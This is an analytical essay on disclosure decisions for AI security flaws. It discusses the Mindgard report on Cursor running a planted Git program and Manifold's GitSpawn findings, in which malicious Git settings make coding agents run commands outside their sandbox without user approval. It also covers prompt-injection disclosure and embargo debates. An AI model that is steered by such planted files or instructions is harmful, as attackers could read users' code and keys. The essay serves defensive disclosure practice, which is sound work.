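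| Weekly chance that attackers find the flaw | Kept private for 30 weeks | Published, fix in 2 weeks | Published, no fix within 30 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 7.7 | 6 | 90 |
| 20% | 26 | 6 | 90 |

If attackers have a 20% chance of discovering the flaw each week, publication is clearly better as long as it brings a fix. Without a fix, publication is worse whatever the weekly chance, because secrecy would allow only 30 weeks of attacks even if attackers had known about the flaw from the first day. A method for removing an open model's refusals is therefore a very poor candidate for publication.

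The result at 2% is easily reversed. If attacks rose fivefold, as detections did in Cyentia's first report, the harm from publication would be 10, and secrecy would be better. Secrecy would also be better if the fix took three weeks, which would put the harm from publication at 9. If publication only shortened the wait from 30 weeks to 12, as Arora and colleagues' average might suggest, the harm would be 36, more than under secrecy at either rate.

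That average may be too pessimistic for a dismissed finding. Many of the vendors in Arora and colleagues' data were presumably already working on a patch, whereas a developer that has dismissed a report has not started and may be able to finish quickly. Zoom removed its hidden web server the day after Leitschuh published, though this famous success is weak evidence of how developers usually respond.

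The chance that the developer ignores the publication matters even more. If that chance is *f*, publication leads to an average of 6 + 84*f* weeks of attack. At a 2% weekly discovery rate, publication is better only if *f* is below about 2%, and hardly anyone could be that confident about a developer that has already refused. At a 20% discovery rate, *f* can be as high as 24%.

However, a developer that has dismissed a finding may take much longer than 30 weeks to fix it without pressure. If the flaw lasted 60 weeks, secrecy would lead to about 26 weeks of attacks even at the 2% rate.

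### What the sum leaves out

The calculation leaves out the steps customers can take to protect themselves after publication. If half of them switched off the assistant's sending feature on the first day, the harm from publication would fall from 6 to 3. When no fix is possible, it would fall from 90 to 45, which is still more than the harm from secrecy. More than nine in ten customers would have to switch the feature off before publication became better than secrecy at the 2% rate. That might happen if a few large businesses used the product and the red-teamer could reach them all, but then it would be safer to tell them privately.

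The calculation also counts every week of secret attack as equally harmful, though a spy who reads three people's mail for a year does a different kind of damage from criminals who attack thousands of customers in a weekend. Bilge and Dumitras's results suggest that secret attacks usually reach few people, so tripling may be far too small an increase for a flaw that anyone can exploit. But those few may be dissidents or journalists, for whom the harm is severe.

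When customers must update software themselves, attacks continue after the developer releases a fix. A patch released after 30 weeks of secrecy would also show attackers the flaw, and customers would still take weeks to install it. The installation delay therefore adds roughly the same harm whether or not the red-teamer publishes, unless secrecy means that no patch ever appears.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that attackers find the flaw but don't use it, which Mosk's figures suggest is common. If publication doesn't affect the chance that they use it, the expected harms with and without publication shrink in the same proportion, and the comparison doesn't change. If a public exploit makes attackers more likely to use the flaw, the calculation is too favourable to publication.

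Publishing one finding can also affect how developers treat later reports. A developer that expects red-teamers to publish may read the next report more carefully, or it may tighten its terms and suspend more accounts. Both effects are hard to estimate from a single flaw, but they matter to the question Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask about the whole field.

The weekly chance of discovery is the hardest number to estimate, but a red-teamer has some evidence. The estimate should be higher for a flaw that took an afternoon to find with a free AI model than for one that took months of specialised work, for which even 2% may be too high. If the developer closes the report as a duplicate, at least one other person has found the same flaw, provided the two reports do describe the same one.

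The developer may also be able to check whether attackers have already found a flaw. After Wiz's report, GitHub searched its records for the unusual activity that the exploit would cause and found no sign that anyone else had used it. A red-teamer can ask for the same search before deciding whether to publish. Evidence of an attack would mean that the flaw was no longer secret, though finding none doesn't prove that it will stay secret.

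## Deciding how much to publish, and when

A red-teamer who has run out of private options, and who expects publication to reduce harm, still has to decide how much to publish. The calculation for the email assistant assumed that publication would triple the attacks, but the increase would depend on what was published. A notice advising customers to stop the assistant from sending mail on its own would help attackers far less than a finished script would, and might protect customers almost as well.

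### From a bare warning to exploit code

| What the red-teamer publishes | What customers gain | What attackers gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A warning with no detail | They can switch off a feature, if they believe the warning | A hint about which product to attack |
| The flaw and a workaround | They can check whether they are exposed and protect themselves | A description that a skilled person or an AI agent may turn into an attack |
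| A video of a harmless demonstration | Evidence that the flaw is real | Whatever they can read on the screen |
| Full exploit code | A way to test a workaround or a fix | An attack that takes almost no skill to use |

A bare warning is the safest of these options to publish but also the easiest to deny. The developer can call the flaw theoretical, as Intel did when Niels Ferguson withheld the details of his attack. The warning is more credible if someone independent, such as a coordinator, has confirmed the finding.

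Describing the flaw and a workaround usually helps customers most, but the workaround can reveal the attack. An attacker learns little from "Turn off automatic sending" but nearly everything from advice to block programs with a certain name from running in a certain folder.

A video can persuade people who would never read an advisory, but it doesn't show them what to do about the problem. Viewers can pause it and copy any planted instructions, so the red-teamer should blur them.

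Exploit code helps administrators check a workaround and other developers test their own products. The red-teamer can send it privately to anyone who asks and has a good reason. Posting it publicly therefore mainly helps people the red-teamer doesn't know, some of whom are attackers.

Timing matters as much as detail, because a red-teamer can add information later but can't take it back. They might publish a warning on the first day, a description of the flaw once customers have had time to act, and the test after most customers have a fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the red-teamer has much less reason to hold back the description.

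### Mindgard's report to Cursor

In July 2026, the AI security firm Mindgard published full details of a flaw in Cursor, seven months after reporting it privately. When someone opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker had put a program with the right name there, Cursor ran it without asking. The program could then read the user's code and the keys to their online services.

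Mindgard demonstrated this safely by putting a renamed copy of the Windows calculator in a project and opening the project in Cursor. Calculators kept appearing while the project was open.

According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard emailed Cursor's security address on 15 December 2025, the day it found the flaw, and again three days later, but nobody answered. On 13 January it asked on LinkedIn for a contact on Cursor's security staff. Two days later, Cursor's chief information security officer replied that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bounty programme on HackerOne, and sent the invitation manually.

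Mindgard resubmitted the report that day. On 16 January the programme closed it as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reopened the report the same day after reproducing the attack. On 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for an update in February, twice in March and again on 1 April. HackerOne also contacted Cursor, but no update came.

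Cursor was dealing with other researchers during these months. The Hacker News (2026) found that Cursor had published an advisory on 13 February for a different flaw involving Git, which the security firm Novee had reported. When Mindgard asked for an update three days later, Cursor did not reply.

Mindgard's private proof had not been enough to get a decision from Cursor. Its harmless calculator demonstration worked on the released product, and the bounty platform had reproduced it. A program that stole real keys would have proved nothing more, and it probably would not have led Cursor to decide either.

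Mindgard told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, and did so on 14 July, 211 days after its first email. Project Zero would have published after 90 days and CERT/CC after 45. Aaron Portnoy, who wrote the post, had once run the Zero Day Initiative, so he had long experience of disclosure deadlines. He called full disclosure "the nuclear option" and said Mindgard reserved it for when everything else had failed.

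The post told companies how to block the planted program and advised everyone else to open unfamiliar projects only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could delete afterwards. Customers could therefore take precautions before a fix existed. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a post on Cursor's forum, a customer wrote that their company's security team had paused the use of Cursor because press coverage suggested the flaw was unresolved.

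Mindgard also gave attackers a complete description of an unfixed flaw in a product with more than seven million users. It could have published only the advice about virtual machines, but readers could easily have ignored that advice without knowing the reason for it. The details were also largely public by then, because on 4 June the security firm Cymulate had described the same weakness in several AI coding tools, including GitHub's, Google's and OpenAI's. Cursor had dismissed Cymulate's report on Cursor's command-line tool as "informative" after eight days.

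Full disclosure in July was therefore defensible. Mindgard's delay is harder to justify, since the developer's silence was already clear by April. A short warning then would have let careful customers protect themselves three months earlier, at little risk.

### Cursor's reply

Cursor responded the day after publication in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The company said the finding was out of scope because customers share responsibility for security and decide which projects to open. It pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only when the malicious file had exactly the right name and location. Customers who handled untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor admitted that it had not told Mindgard of its decision promptly, and took responsibility for that.

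Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* answered that a company may decide which reports it pays for, but that this decision doesn't determine whether its customers are safe. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features people had bought Cursor to use. The attack ran while the project was still loading. Mindgard added that Cursor had not shown that Workspace Trust stopped it, though Mindgard had not tested this itself.

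Cursor's argument about responsibility would be stronger if users knew they were taking a risk. Programmers open strangers' projects to read them, and Cursor gave no sign that opening one could run a program. Other makers of developer tools had taken responsibility for fixing the same weakness. In 2020 a researcher demonstrated it in a tool that stores Git passwords, also with a renamed calculator, and the tool's maintainers patched it.

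The public CVE record also came from outside Cursor. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVEs, reserved an identifier the day after Mindgard's post and published it two days later. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rated the severity of CVE-2026-63093 at 8.8 out of 10.

### When Cursor fixed the flaw

Accounts conflict on whether Cursor fixed the flaw before or after Mindgard published. Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* that the company had silently patched it just before. The customer on Cursor's forum had also seen press reports quoting a Cursor spokesperson who said the company "addressed" the issue on 13 July, one day before publication.

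Cursor's other statements don't fit that date well. The It's FOSS article *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, written the day after Mindgard's post, quoted a spokesperson as saying "we are addressing this", which describes unfinished work. Cursor's forum statement that same day recommended Workspace Trust and named no fixed version. If the company had fixed the program two days earlier, it would have had good reason to say so.

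In August, Cursor updated the statement to say that the program now found Git by itself and rejected any copy inside the open folder. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026), a log of the program's releases, shows that the newest version on 27 July was 3.13.21. The first version that Cursor has publicly called safe therefore came out at least 13 days after Mindgard published.

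An earlier fix is still possible. Cursor may have made part of the fix on 13 July and the rest later, or named a later version to be cautious. Before Cursor confirmed any change, the customer on the forum reported, without giving a version number, that a recent version no longer ran the planted file, even with Workspace Trust off. VulnCheck's record lists only version 3.2.16 as affected and names no fixed version, so it doesn't show when the fix was made.

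Mindgard could have checked whether Cursor had already fixed the flaw by testing the current version on the morning it published its findings. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that the company had tested nothing newer than version 3.2.16, which it last checked on 30 April. The evidence therefore supports a fix after publication. The earlier date for the fix depends on a spokesperson's remark, which Cursor's own statement did not repeat.

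Publicity probably mattered whether Cursor fixed the flaw on 13 July or in late July or August. The first date was six weeks after Mindgard told HackerOne of its plan, and the later ones followed the press coverage. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Cursor took only three days to fix the flaw that Manifold Security sent it on 20 July, six days after Mindgard's post. But Cursor had also fixed other researchers' findings before the publicity, so Manifold may simply have reached a more attentive member of staff.

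### GitSpawn and the detail Manifold withheld

Manifold also found the same weakness in several developers' coding agents, which made it harder to choose a publication date. A project's Git settings can name a command that Git runs during routine work, and many coding agents run Git in the background. A project could therefore run a stranger's command on the user's computer, outside the agent's sandbox and without the user's approval.

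On 1 September 2026 Manifold published eight such flaws in seven agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported that four were still unpatched: one each in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build, and one of the two in Claude Code. Manifold had retested them that day, so customers knew which products were still exposed.

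The developers had between 43 and 67 days to respond. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's account of the affair, lists what each did. Alibaba accepted the report on Qwen Code but had not yet fixed the flaw. xAI closed the report on Grok Build as a duplicate of one it had already dismissed as "informative". The makers of Hermes never assessed the finding, although Manifold contacted them six times through five channels. Anthropic closed the report on Claude Code's remaining flaw as a duplicate of an internal ticket.

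Only xAI had clearly dismissed the weakness, and Alibaba might have deserved more time. But Manifold could not easily have given each developer a separate publication date, because describing the flaw in one agent would have shown attackers what to try in the others. OpenAI published its own CVEs for the same kind of flaw that day and credited three unrelated groups of researchers.

Secrecy now did little to protect users. A researcher had described how to abuse the Git setting in 2022, and the security company Sonar had published the same problem in Claude Code in April 2026. Five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates. Downloading a project with Git in the usual way doesn't copy the dangerous setting, so the attack needed another route, such as a zip file. Users could take the fairly easy precaution of not opening folders they received that way with an affected agent.

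When Manifold described Claude Code's unpatched flaw, it named the feature involved, a paid code review, but not the Git setting. Customers could avoid the feature without learning how to attack it. A determined attacker could probably have worked out the setting, since OpenAI had named three settings in its notices and Git has a limited number that can run commands. Leaving it out would have done more to stop people who only copy what they read.

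Withholding the setting also made testing harder for defenders. paddo used a script that only recorded the time to test the Claude Code flaw that Anthropic had patched, and found it closed on the current version. paddo could not do the same for the unpatched flaw, because the setting was secret and each review cost money. Anthropic's release notes had not mentioned the fix, so testing was one of the few ways a user could confirm it.

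Publication doesn't guarantee an audience either. A link to the findings posted on Hacker News, a popular technology forum, received three points and one comment. A red-teamer who publishes mainly to protect customers should also write to the largest ones directly.

### Whether to report every prompt injection in private

The security researcher Michael Bargury thinks private reporting is the wrong starting point for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that nobody can fix prompt injection, so a developer that blocks one prompt leaves its product open to the next, which often appears the same day. When the developer announces a fix, users wrongly think they are safe.

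Bargury thinks the risk follows from the product's design. An agent can do anything for an attacker who takes control of it that it can do for its user, so more capable agents are more dangerous. He thinks users need to see what might go wrong to choose sensibly between agents. He compares prompt injections to malware, which researchers share openly instead of reporting each new example to Microsoft or Apple. He still wants researchers to report mistakes in an agent's architecture privately, because the developer can correct those.

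One objection to publishing a prompt is that it arms attackers, and the comparison with malware partly supports this. As Bargury acknowledges, researchers usually publish a malware file's hash, which lets other people recognise the file without giving them a copy. Prompts have no good equivalent, because changing one word changes the hash, and anyone who can read the prompt itself can paste it into an email. Criminals also already have the malware that is in circulation, but they may not have a red-teamer's prompt.

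His premise is also too broad for some products. Nobody can make the email assistant ignore every hidden instruction, but its developer can stop it from sending documents to unknown addresses. A private report gives the developer time to make that change before attackers learn of the flaw.

Bargury is right that users need to know what risk remains after the fix. A red-teamer can tell them that a stranger's message may still control the assistant, how often this happened in testing, and which permissions made it dangerous, without publishing the attack message. Disclosing this much is easier to defend after a dismissal. A developer that closes a report because everyone knows about prompt injection has accepted much of Bargury's argument, and can't easily object when someone tells its customers the same thing.

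### The dispute over embargoes

Open-source maintainers had a wider argument in the spring of 2026 about whether embargoes still make sense. An embargo is an agreed period during which those who know about a flaw keep it secret while somebody writes a fix. On the oss-security mailing list, Alan Coopersmith wrote that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to share Jeremy Stanley's doubts about keeping AI-found flaws secret. Coopersmith linked to discussions by the developers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system.

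In May, Jacob Bachmeyer made the most careful case against embargoes. He argued that keeping a flaw secret takes work and can delay the patch. The secrecy is worthwhile only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime, and anyone can run the same tool on the same code. An honest researcher who finds the flaw this way sends the maintainers a duplicate report, but a criminal starts attacking while they are still keeping it secret. Bachmeyer suggested that maintainers treat duplicate reports as a sign that the flaw is already half public, abandon the embargo, and fix the flaw faster.

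Someone writing as ROI AI from a company's sales address took the other side, arguing that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, whereas publication pressures them and helps attackers. They accepted that maintainers could work on a fix in public without revealing the sensitive details. They also wrote that one of their most effective uses of language models was looking for engineers who spell out flaws in public. Bachmeyer suspected he was arguing with a machine built to promote a product. Even so, an attacker could use language models the same way, and Madhavapeddy's experiment with a rough hint had shown how well that might work.

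Both arguments depend on somebody writing a fix. Maintainers who drop an embargo can repair the flaw in public within days, with help from volunteers, but an outsider can't repair an assistant that runs on its developer's servers. A dismissal weakens the case for an embargo, because there is no coming fix to protect. It also weakens the case for publishing everything, because publication may not lead to a fix. Cursor's customers could at least protect themselves by changing how they opened projects. If customers can't protect themselves, the red-teamer should normally withhold the method.

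### The unilateralist's curse

Duplicate reports create another problem, because each finder can publish without asking the others. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the finding is too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions the virus at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

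Even careful, well-meaning people will make different errors when they estimate the value of publishing, and the person with the most optimistic estimate acts first. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each person who knows about the flaw independently has a 10% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them mistakenly publishes is 41% with five people (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% with 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

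Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgement suggests. The finders can discuss the decision, vote on it or defer to the rest of the group. Requiring at least three of the five to agree before anyone published would reduce the chance of a mistake from 41% to under 1%.

Red-teamers rarely know who the other finders are, but the developer or the bounty platform does. Someone whose report is marked as a duplicate can ask the developer or platform for an introduction to the earlier reporter. If that fails, they can show the evidence and a draft to two or three experienced people who have no stake in the outcome, and take it seriously if most of them oppose publication. Silence from the other finders is weaker evidence against publishing. They may have decided that publication was dangerous, but they may also have signed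 a confidentiality agreement, lost interest or never tested the flaw again.

The figures also depend on finders making independent errors. If they all rely on the same mistaken fact, such as an old test result, they will tend to make the same error, and a vote among them won't help much. Talking to someone with different evidence would be more useful.

The developer's staff may know about safeguards that an outsider can't see, and the red-teamer should ask about them. But publication would also embarrass the developer, so the red-teamer shouldn't treat its preference for secrecy as disinterested. If every party can veto publication, the most cautious or most self-interested one decides. A confidentiality clause that lasts until the developer agrees to publication gives it such a veto.

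Mindgard had some outside support for its decision to publish in July. Cymulate had independently found the same kind of flaw and already published it. HackerOne had known of Mindgard's plan for six weeks and had responded with guidance on disclosure. Neither fact proves that every detail needed to be public, but a red-teamer without such support should be slower to publish as much.
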